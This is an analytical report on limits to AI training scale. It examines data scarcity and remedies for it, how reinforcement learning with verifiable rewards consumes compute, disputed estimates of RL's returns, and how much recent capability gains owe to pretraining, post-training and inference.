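Repetition works better if training discourages memorisation. The usual method is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step so that the model keeps only patterns that the data repeatedly reinforce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens and found that their largest models needed about 30 times the standard weight decay. With that change, loss kept falling as models grew, whereas with the standard method it eventually rose. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the standard weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

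Kim and colleagues gained more by ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times the data. Their main figure, 5.17 times, is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single small model trained partly on text generated by an eight-model ensemble kept 83 per cent of the improvement.

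A factor of 3.75 would almost cover the 2028 shortfall, but achieving it took far more compute, relative to the size of the dataset, than a frontier developer would have. Training those five models took thousands of times as much compute as one compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens. A 2e29 FLOP run on 200 trillion tokens would have only about 17 times the compute of one such pass if the optimum is 20 tokens per parameter, or 200 times if it is 240. The gain is also untested at scale, since the largest dataset in these experiments had 1.6 billion tokens.

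Smaller gains may take less compute. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on both the original text and a copy with random words hidden, a method inspired by diffusion language models. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. The second forward pass for each batch adds a modest amount of compute compared with training an ensemble.

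### Synthetic and rewritten text

Developers can also have a model write new training text. The main danger is model collapse, in which rare kinds of text gradually disappear and outputs become more uniform as models train on the output of earlier models. The severity depends on what the model writes and how much human text stays in the training data.

Rewriting existing documents has produced the best results so far. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports on more than 1,000 models trained with web text, rephrased text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these. With large data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and mixtures with generated textbooks showed the pattern that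 theories of model collapse predict.

The models in that study had at most 3 billion parameters, according to *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026). The same paper describes another study in which the benefit of synthetic maths text levelled off near 300 billion tokens, and sooner for larger models. A plateau is not surprising, because rewriting a fixed set of documents can't supply endless new information.

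Rewriting the data need not take much compute. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training data. An 8-billion-parameter model would use about 6e24 FLOP to read 200 trillion tokens and write as many again, which is about 0.003% of a 2e29 FLOP training run. Producing good text is harder. *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that no single technique was enough, and that good results were even harder to ensure for larger models and training budgets.

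Generating more original text would take much more compute. Epoch AI considered a model that reasons step by step to produce data good enough for a successor trained with ten times as much compute. Generating the dataset would take about as much compute as training the successor, roughly doubling the total. This works best where a program can check the answers, as in maths and coding, because the developer can discard wrong ones. Reinforcement learning can use the same checks, and it depends more on tasks than on text.

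### What scarcity would cost a 2e29 FLOP run

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much a data shortage would reduce the effective compute of a 2e29 FLOP run. Suppose the developer wants 2,800 trillion tokens but has 200 trillion, a fourteenth as many. Under the analyst's rule, it makes 3.8 passes over the data and trains a model 3.8 times larger than it would with unlimited data. Suppose also that repeated tokens are worth 60 to 80 per cent as much as fresh ones, about what Chai and Xiong measured for four epochs over a fixed billion tokens. With both exponents in the law set to 0.34, the run would reach the same loss as one of 7e28 to 9e28 FLOP with unlimited fresh data.

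At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the data shortfall would be only 4x. If repeated tokens were worth 90 per cent as much as fresh ones, the run would perform like a run of about 1.6e29 FLOP. If compute grows 4x a year, losses of this size delay pretraining by two to nine months.

The true penalty could be larger, because Xu and colleagues found that this form of scaling law underestimates how much limited data harms large models, and the effect on sparse models is unknown. Better regularisation, rewritten text or a larger supply of useful video would reduce the penalty. Scarcity is therefore more likely to lower the return on pretraining than to stop it by 2030. The return would keep falling after that, because each fourfold increase in compute doubles the number of tokens a run needs, while Villalobos and colleagues expect the web to grow by at most 10 per cent a year.

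## How reinforcement learning uses compute, and how far it scales

As good text runs short, developers have more reason to spend compute on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own training data by attempting problems. Generating the attempts takes a lot of chip time, and each one yields little information, so researchers disagree about how much the extra compute can improve models.

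### One training step

Most published methods for RL with verifiable rewards are variants of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One step goes as follows, with the batch size that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used for maths:

1. The developer picks 48 problems, and the model writes 16 attempts at each. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities.
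2. A program checks each final answer and gives the attempt a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each attempt with the others at the same problem and calculates its advantage.
4. The computer adjusts the parameters so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less probable.

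The advantage A of attempt i, which earned reward r, is:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong attempt has −0.58. If the model gets seven right, each right attempt has an advantage of only +0.38, and the wrong one has −2.65. Each attempt with the rarer outcome therefore gets more weight. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

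Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, even mistaken steps in an attempt that succeeded, so it takes many attempts to distinguish useful steps from useless ones.

The parameters may also have changed since the model wrote an attempt. To correct for this, the update multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current parameters to its probability when the model generated it. A cap on the ratio keeps a few tokens from dominating the update. Small numerical differences between the generation software and the training software distort the ratio. To reduce these differences, Khatri and colleagues calculated the network's last step in 32-bit arithmetic, which raised the pass rate that training would eventually approach from 52 to 61 per cent.

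### Why generating attempts takes so long

Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6, so generation should account for only a quarter of the total FLOP. Its share rises when many groups of attempts are all right or all wrong, because the developer can discard those attempts without training on them. Generation accounts for most of the FLOP once the developer discards more than two-thirds of the tokens.

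Generation takes a much larger share of chip time. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters from memory. In generation, each token depends on the one before, so the chip must read the parameters again for every token. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or 1.7 trillion parameters in 16-bit format. With one attempt in progress, it performs 2 FLOP for each parameter it reads, so it runs at about 0.3 per cent of its peak speed. It would need about 300 simultaneous attempts to reach the peak. The chip must also read each attempt's stored results for earlier tokens, so long attempts keep utilisation low even in large batches.

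Attempts also differ in length, and a system that waits for the longest one leaves chips idle. Khatri and colleagues assigned some chips to generation and others to training, then compared two ways of coordinating them. In the first, the generators finished a large batch before the trainers used it. In the second, the generators produced attempts continuously and switched to new parameters mid-attempt. Both approached similar final scores, but the second needed much less compute.

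Chip-hours are therefore a poor measure of the FLOP in an RL run. If a developer reports that RL took half of its training time, RL may still have used far less than half of the FLOP.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI has said that it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that this almost certainly refers to RL compute rather than total training compute. OpenAI's chart includes an early version of o1 that had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scored about 25 per cent on AIME, a difficult maths competition. A model with so little compute in total could hardly have scored that high.

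DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with RL for about 100,000 GPU-hours, 3.75 per cent of the time pretraining had taken. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for R1 itself, 6e23 FLOP or about 20 per cent of pretraining, now looks too high. DeepSeek's H800 chips have about the same peak speed as H100s, so in 100,000 GPU-hours they could perform only 3.6e23 FLOP at full 16-bit speed, and about 1.1e23 at 30 per cent utilisation. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek reported that all post-training used more than 10 per cent as much compute as pretraining.

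When xAI launched Grok 4, it showed a chart in which RL compute was about equal to pretraining compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, doubts that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had reached that ratio by November 2025, but thinks they were probably close.

| Model | RL compute | Relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 1e20 FLOP | under 0.01% | Number and length of attempts |
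| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 1e23 FLOP | under 1% | 140,000 H100-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 1e23 FLOP | 3.75% | 100,000 H800-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | not disclosed | over 10% for all post-training | Developer's statement |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | perhaps 2.5e26 FLOP | about 100% | Launch chart and outside estimate of the total |

The Grok 4 figure assumes that RL used half of Epoch AI's estimated total of 5e26 FLOP. Good benchmark scores are weak evidence of a large RL run, because Microsoft and Nvidia got them with little RL, partly by first training their models on reasoning examples generated by other companies' models.

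Public disclosures in 2026 have covered the results of RL more than the amount of compute used. In April, Meta reported that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*). The compute used can't be calculated from the number of steps alone.

### Why the rapid growth had to end

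RL compute was able to grow so fast because it started from almost nothing. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Later that year, Epoch AI argued that the growth could not last. Once RL takes up a large part of total training compute, it can only grow about as fast as the total, which Epoch put at roughly 4x a year.

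The date when RL compute catches up with total training compute depends on the starting gap. Growth of 10x every four months is 1,000x a year, so RL gains on total training compute by a factor of 250 a year. If RL started at 6e23 FLOP when the largest training runs used 1e26, it would close the gap in about 11 months. A gap of 1,000x would take 15 months to close. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so xAI may have closed the gap sooner than this calculation suggests.

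After that, shifting more training compute to RL helps little. A developer that raises RL's share from half to nine-tenths gets only 1.8 times as much RL compute. Any larger increase requires more chips or longer runs, as in pretraining. Epoch AI pointed out that progress in reasoning models could continue if it came mainly from better data and algorithms.

### Fitting a curve to RL

Khatri's study, whose recommended recipe is called ScaleRL, is the largest public test of whether a developer can predict the returns to RL compute. The experiments took more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 system. Most used an 8-billion-parameter model and 53,000 maths problems, with 1,000 of the problems held back for testing. Khatri and colleagues fitted this S-shaped curve to the pass rate R on the test problems after an amount of compute C:

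R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent, and the S-curve gave more stable fits than the power law used for pretraining loss.

In the main test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. They did the same with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, predicting from 16,000 chip-hours to 45,000. With a sixth of the RL compute, Scout outperformed the smaller model, so a stronger base model can substitute for a lot of RL.

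The study also compared training recipes. Some changes raised the ceiling, including a different loss function, larger batches and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. Others mainly changed how quickly training approached it. Several methods that did better early in training did worse later, so a company that picks its recipe from short experiments alone may pick the wrong one. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of one another, so smaller differences between recipes could be chance.

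When B is about 2, close to the study's value for its best recipe, the curve flattens quickly. The model makes 80 per cent of its total gain by the time compute reaches twice C_mid, 94 per cent by four times and 99 per cent by ten times. The formula applies to a fixed model and set of problems, so a developer that wants to use a thousand times more compute productively probably needs a larger model and more problems.

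These predictions also don't extrapolate far. The main test extrapolated by a factor of two, whereas Meta extrapolated its pretraining law by a factor of nearly 4,000 for Llama 3. At 30 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chip-hours on a GB200 system come to about 3e23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what xAI may have used on RL for Grok 4.

A later test found more variation. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then continued training to step 350. The two curves were almost identical over the first 200 steps. When the model trained only on maths problems, the later results were closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling. When they added coding problems, progress levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts held up well on maths tests but were less reliable for coding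 and planning. Developers can't yet tell from the early part of a run which curve it will follow.

### Ord's argument from OpenAI's charts

Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate returns over a much wider range of compute. For o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, but 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. In a second chart, the score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute increased 10,000-fold from early versions of o1 to the final o3. RL therefore seems to need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. In general, multiplying RL compute by x raises scores about as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of x.

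Other research suggests that 100 times more pretraining compute, about the increase from one GPT generation to the next, improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. By Ord's rule, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce the same improvement, and no developer could afford that starting from Grok 4's level.

Early increases in reinforcement learning (RL) added little to total training compute. If RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9 per cent. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In *How Well Does RL Scale* (October 2025), Ord expected that RL could grow perhaps tenfold more before further increases added substantially to the total. The November version allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

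By Ord's figures, RL could still bring a sizeable gain by 2030. A 2e29 FLOP run that used half its compute for RL would have 400 times as much RL compute as Grok 4 may have had. Under the square-root rule, this would improve performance as much as a 20-fold increase in inference compute. On a test where scores rise as they did on AIME, it would add about 39 percentage points in the middle of the range. Unlike the gains from o1 to o3, this gain would carry the full cost of a 400-fold larger run.

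Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) points out that the estimate relies on a few points from one company's charts, mostly for one maths competition. Ord also argues that the improvement from o3 to GPT-5 fits his rule, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL it used for GPT-5. Better methods could steepen the slope. According to Epoch AI, the ScaleRL recipe has more than twice the slope of ordinary GRPO on comparable tests, though at far lower compute than OpenAI's runs. Doubling the slope would reduce a required 10,000-fold increase in compute to 100-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when RL was a tiny part of its costs.

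Ord and his critics agree that much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning well, which raises the cost of every answer. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to reach about 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost. RL has also enabled models to complete tasks that earlier models couldn't complete with any amount of inference, and an exchange rate between RL and inference can't measure that gain.

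### How much information an attempt provides

Ord also gives a reason to expect poor returns. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compares how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in RL. In pretraining, the next token provides at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model predicts well. In RL, a right-or-wrong score provides at most 1 bit for a whole attempt. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. An agent working on a long software task might write a million tokens to get that one bit.

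The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Bits per sample* adds that most attempts provide much less than 1 bit. If the model has a probability p of giving the right answer, then:

- Seeing the right answer provides −log₂(p) bits.
- Learning only whether its own answer was right provides an average of −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At p = 0.5, seeing the answer and getting the score each give 1 bit. At p = 0.01, seeing the answer gives 6.6 bits and the score gives 0.08 bits. The group calculation has the same problem. With 16 attempts and a 1 per cent chance of success on each, 85 per cent of groups contain no right answer and so produce no update. RL works best on problems that the model solves some of the time, so it needs a strong base model, and developers have to keep supplying harder problems as the model improves.

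These figures are upper limits on information and don't determine how fast a model improves. As readers of Ord's essay pointed out, a constant disadvantage doesn't explain his shallow slope either. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining, its curve would lie further to the right on a logarithmic chart but rise just as steeply. The slope is shallower only if each FLOP provides less information as training proceeds. This could happen because attempts get longer. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the average attempt grew fairly steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. That would halve the slope, which accounts for much of the effect Ord wants to explain, but not all of it.

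Each bit of information from RL may also be more useful than a bit from pretraining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, notes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. It argues that predicting the next token teaches a model mostly things unrelated to finishing a task, whereas every bit of reward concerns success. As evidence, it says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. On this view, RL is efficient when the base model needs only a small, precise adjustment, but hopeless for learning a language from scratch. Ord similarly suspects that RL produces great depth in the areas developers choose to train, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with pretraining.

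### Whether RL adds abilities or only makes them reliable

If RL only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, the base model limits what RL can achieve. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

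Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but worse when given many. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the base models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. That number barely changed across versions of GRPO, and it fell with more training.

A two-problem example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent. After RL, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Average success on one attempt rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent. But given 400 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 98 per cent chance of solving the second, while the RL model still never solves the second.

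The main counter-evidence came from longer training on more varied tasks. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 chip-hours. They reported that the trained model found solution strategies its base model had not, and that coverage improved most on tasks where the base model had been weakest.

Cheng and colleagues found both effects in the same model. After 200 steps of RL on maths, a Qwen model usually improved on single attempts at maths benchmarks but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, the RL model's success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on single attempts and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024 attempts. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark.

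They also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question from each model. The RL model used fewer strategies, an average of 2.66 per question against 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7 per cent of its answers followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the RL model's answers used a faster binary search.

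A strategy that is missing from 16 answers might still appear in 16,000. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that RL can raise or lower pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) at large k just by changing how often the model uses strategies it already has. Suppose RL makes a model use an existing strategy more often, which raises its chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 per attempt. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts then rises from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. We therefore can't tell from a rise or fall in pass@k whether RL creates abilities.

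The distinction matters less for forecasting than it seems, because making a rare solution reliable gives users something new. A solution that a model finds once in a million attempts has little practical value, especially when nobody can check the answers automatically. But Yue's result shows that RL can make a model lose rare but useful strategies, and a developer that trains on too narrow a set of problems may make the model worse at others. The published experiments used far less compute than the largest commercial runs, so they don't rule out that RL at that scale could produce something entirely new, as RL did in the board game Go.

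### Bringing RL into pretraining

RL in its usual form can't replace pretraining. *Bits per sample* gives the example of an untrained model completing the words "The sky is". In pretraining, the model sees the right token immediately, but in RL it would have perhaps 100,000 wrong guesses rejected before it found that token.

Several methods therefore combine the two. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong and colleagues had a model reason before predicting the next token and rewarded it if the prediction matched the text. This makes any document a source of checkable RL problems. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, used mathematical text and skipped tokens that were easy to predict.

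Later in 2025, Nvidia researchers proposed RLP, short for Reinforcement Learning Pretraining, which replaces the right-or-wrong score with a graded one:

reward = log p(next token, with reasoning) − log p(next token, without reasoning)

The reward is positive when reasoning makes the true next token more probable, so the model learns something even when its best guess is wrong. Both groups reported better reasoning scores, but they used models far smaller than the leading ones.

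Either method takes so much compute that it would be hard to apply to a whole pretraining dataset. Suppose a model writes eight attempts of 1,000 tokens for each token of text. At 8 FLOP per parameter for generating and training on each token, a model with 12 trillion active parameters would need about 7.7e17 FLOP for every token of text. A training run of 2e29 FLOP could cover about 260 billion tokens, or 0.13 per cent of a 200-trillion-token dataset. Shorter reasoning would raise that share, but developers would probably still reserve the method for passages where reasoning helps.

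They more often prepare for RL with mid-training, which is next-token training on examples that resemble the later tasks. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* explains that this raises the model's success rate enough for RL to begin. All these methods rely on a pretrained model and still use the next token as a target, so they modify pretraining rather than replace it.

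### The supply of tasks and the length of attempts

RL needs an environment for each task, with a problem, any tools the model can use and a reliable way to score the result. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might not find or create enough varied problems to keep scaling. The model also learns little from problems it already solves reliably, so ScaleRL permanently drops any that the model solves at least 90 per cent of the time.

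A rough calculation suggests that a 2030 run could use millions of long tasks or hundreds of millions of shorter ones. If the model has 12 trillion active parameters and writes a million tokens per attempt, generating and training on one attempt takes about 1e20 FLOP, not counting attention. A developer with 1e29 FLOP for RL could run about a billion attempts, or 65 million groups of 16. If each task stays useful for ten groups, the developer needs 6.5 million tasks, each long enough to occupy an agent for a million tokens. With attempts of 20,000 tokens, it would need 325 million tasks, compared with the 53,000 in Khatri's maths dataset.

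The tasks also have to cover the work developers want the model to do, because improvement in one area doesn't reliably carry over to others. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same maths problems and found that their scores on many tests outside maths moved in opposite directions.

Long attempts take up calendar time as well as compute. At 80 tokens a second, a million tokens take about three and a half hours to generate, not counting the time to run software tests or other tools. If each update had to wait for a new set of attempts, a 100-day run would fit only about 690 updates, compared with 7,400 in the longest ScaleRL run. Letting the trainers run eight updates ahead, as ScaleRL does, would raise the limit to about 5,500. More chips would allow more attempts per update but would not make each attempt finish sooner. For tasks that take days, developers would need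 faster generation or a way to score partial progress. As *Bits per sample* notes, DeepSeek's report on R1 describes how hard it was to make such scores useful.

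## Whether recent gains come from pretraining, post-training or inference

The claim that post-training now dominates AI progress can mean that it uses most of the training FLOP, that it accounts for most of the recent gain in capability, or that an extra dollar spent on it improves capability more than an extra dollar spent on pretraining. One of these can be true while the others are false.

Suppose that tripling spending on either pretraining or post-training adds 5 points to a model's score. A developer has spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. It keeps the same pretrained model and triples its post-training spending five times.

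| Post-training spending | Share of training cost | Points gained | Cost of 5 more points from post-training | Cost of 5 more points from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1% | 0 | $4 million | $400 million |
| $54 million | 21% | 15 | $108 million | $400 million |
| $486 million | 71% | 25 | $972 million | $400 million |

When post-training spending reaches $54 million, it has produced the whole gain with a fifth of the budget, and additional money is still better spent on it than on pretraining. At $486 million, post-training takes most of the budget, but additional money is better spent on pretraining. The starting figures come from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which uses them to illustrate GPT-4.5's training costs. Epoch judged that, with the first reasoning methods, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining.

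In the few public disclosures, RL's share of FLOP ranges from under 1 per cent to about half, the latter for Grok 4. The other two claims need evidence about capabilities.

### The change in the benchmark trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Reasoning may not explain all of this difference, because the two trends cover different years. In Epoch AI's data, the non-reasoning trend runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 in February 2024, and GPT-4.5 scored 11 points more than Claude 3 Opus a year later. Non-reasoning models were therefore improving at nearly twice their average rate by the end of that period, although GPT-4's score alone has an uncertainty range of 9 points.

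Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the change of pace to April 2024, when progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The first reasoning model came five months later, so reasoning models probably helped sustain the faster pace but can't have started it. Developers also fine-tuned the "non-reasoning" models, so that label doesn't mean pretraining alone.

### One pretrained model, different post-training

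Open models allow a more direct comparison, because some developers release reasoning and non-reasoning versions of what appears to be the same pretrained model. These are their ECI scores:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 140.6 | 146.1 | 5.5 |

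The Qwen pair is the cleanest comparison because Alibaba released both versions in July 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking four months after Kimi K2 and may have made other improvements in between.

The Llama 3.1 family gives a rough idea of how much more pretraining compute the same 6-point gain would require. Its three models were trained on about the same number of tokens, so their compute is roughly proportional to their size. From 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the score rises from 115.4 to 129.0, or 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. From 70 billion to 405 billion, it rises only 4.6 points per tenfold increase. At those rates, gaining 6 points would take 6 to 20 times as much pretraining compute.

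Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reaches a similar answer with a different method. It fits an S-curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for a model family, such as OpenAI's GPT models, then estimates how much compute a non-reasoning model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. On science questions, o1 scored about as well as GPT-4o would have with nine times as much pretraining. Estimates across the maths and science tests range from 1x to 100x, centred on about 10x, although reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the compute. About a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning training helped little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken.

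DeepSeek's models show why comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one isn't a controlled experiment, even when they share a base. DeepSeek partly trained V3 on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so the "non-reasoning" model already had some of the benefit of reasoning training. When DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, V3's score rose by another 4 points, though it was still not a reasoning model. Comparing the pairs may therefore understate what reasoning training contributes. It also can't separate the effects of training from those of inference, because the reasoning versions write much longer answers.

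The switch to reasoning also happened only once, but the reasoning record then rose by about another 26 points, from 136.6 with o1-mini to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Developers must have kept improving the pretrained models, the post-training or the use of inference, and these pairs don't show which mattered most.

### Ord's split between training and inference

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) tried to work out how much of the gain came from RL and how much from longer answers. Ord used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with different limits on how much it reasons. Like Epoch AI, he assumed that Anthropic had built it on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

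Ord plots each model's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it generates and draws a line through the results for 3.7. The line gives the score 3.7 would get with as few tokens as 3.5 used. The gap between that score and 3.5's actual score is the RL boost. The remaining gain, from moving along the line to longer answers, is the inference boost.

| Benchmark | RL boost | Inference boost | Inference share |
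|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The gain on MATH required up to 30 times as many tokens. At $50 per million output tokens, lengthening an answer from 1,000 tokens to 30,000 raises its cost from 5 cents to $1.50. This extra cost recurs with every longer answer, in addition to the developer's one-time cost for RL.

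Epoch AI had used the same two models and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to inference. It compared 3.5 with 3.7 running without extended thinking, and counted the difference as the effect of training. But even then, 3.7 generates two to three times as many tokens as 3.5. Ord attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to inference, which is more accurate for comparing the models at equal cost.

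We still can't tell from his shares how much of the gain would have happened without RL. To work that out, he would also need to know how the older model, 3.5, scores with 30 times as many tokens. If it gained nothing from the extra length, removing either RL or the extra inference would eliminate all 28 points on MATH. Ord himself says RL "opens up" the inference gains. His 82 per cent is best read as the share of the improvement that users have to keep paying for.

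The comparison is also narrow, covering one pair of models from one company on three benchmarks. If Anthropic improved the pretrained model between versions, part of the gain attributed to RL came from pretraining, which, as Ord points out, would strengthen his case. A bigger limitation is that the comparison doesn't show what more RL does after the first generation. Ten times more RL might raise scores at every answer length, make scores rise faster as answers get longer, or only extend the same trend to longer answers. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because each new public model combines RL with other improvements.

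### Whether the inference cost lasts

A developer can turn inference into training data by running a model for a long time on each problem, keeping the successful answers and training the next model to produce them more directly. This process, called distillation, makes gains that first required long reasoning available with shorter answers or in a smaller model.

Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord included a FrontierMath comparison in which the tokens needed for about the same score fell more than eightfold in eight months. Anthropic also made Claude Sonnet 4 much less wordy than Sonnet 3.7. At the fast end of Epoch's rough range, the price of a fixed ability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch cautions that very small models may never be good general agents, and that distilled models tend to do better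 on benchmarks than in other uses.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but that developers achieved much of the progress on advanced benchmarks only by using more expensive models. So both sides can be right, because the best performance still depends on expensive inference even though matching last year's best gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 43 on Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* index at low effort and 57 at maximum effort. The parameters are the same, so the 14-point difference comes from inference.

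Spending per task can also rise because the tasks are larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model writing ten times more tokens to do ten times more work isn't relying on more inference in the sense that should worry investors. If a person would also take ten times longer, the AI's cost relative to human labour hasn't changed. Inference drives the gain only when that relative cost rises. The post suggests that most of the progress in 2025 probably didn't depend on such a rise, though it illustrates the point with made-up data.

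Ord accepts the same test for AI agents. If the length of the tasks they can complete triples each year and their costs also triple, they remain equally competitive with human workers, and they become less competitive only if costs grow faster than task length. The dispute is partly about measurement, because short exam questions show how much extra thinking helps on a fixed task, while the cost of running agents also reflects larger tasks.

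### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI designed GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a large step up in pretraining. Lockwood reports in *GPT 4.5* that the model's chief system architect described having to spread training over several clusters while aiming for another tenfold increase. GPT-4.5 cost users $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 10 to 15 times as much as GPT-4o.

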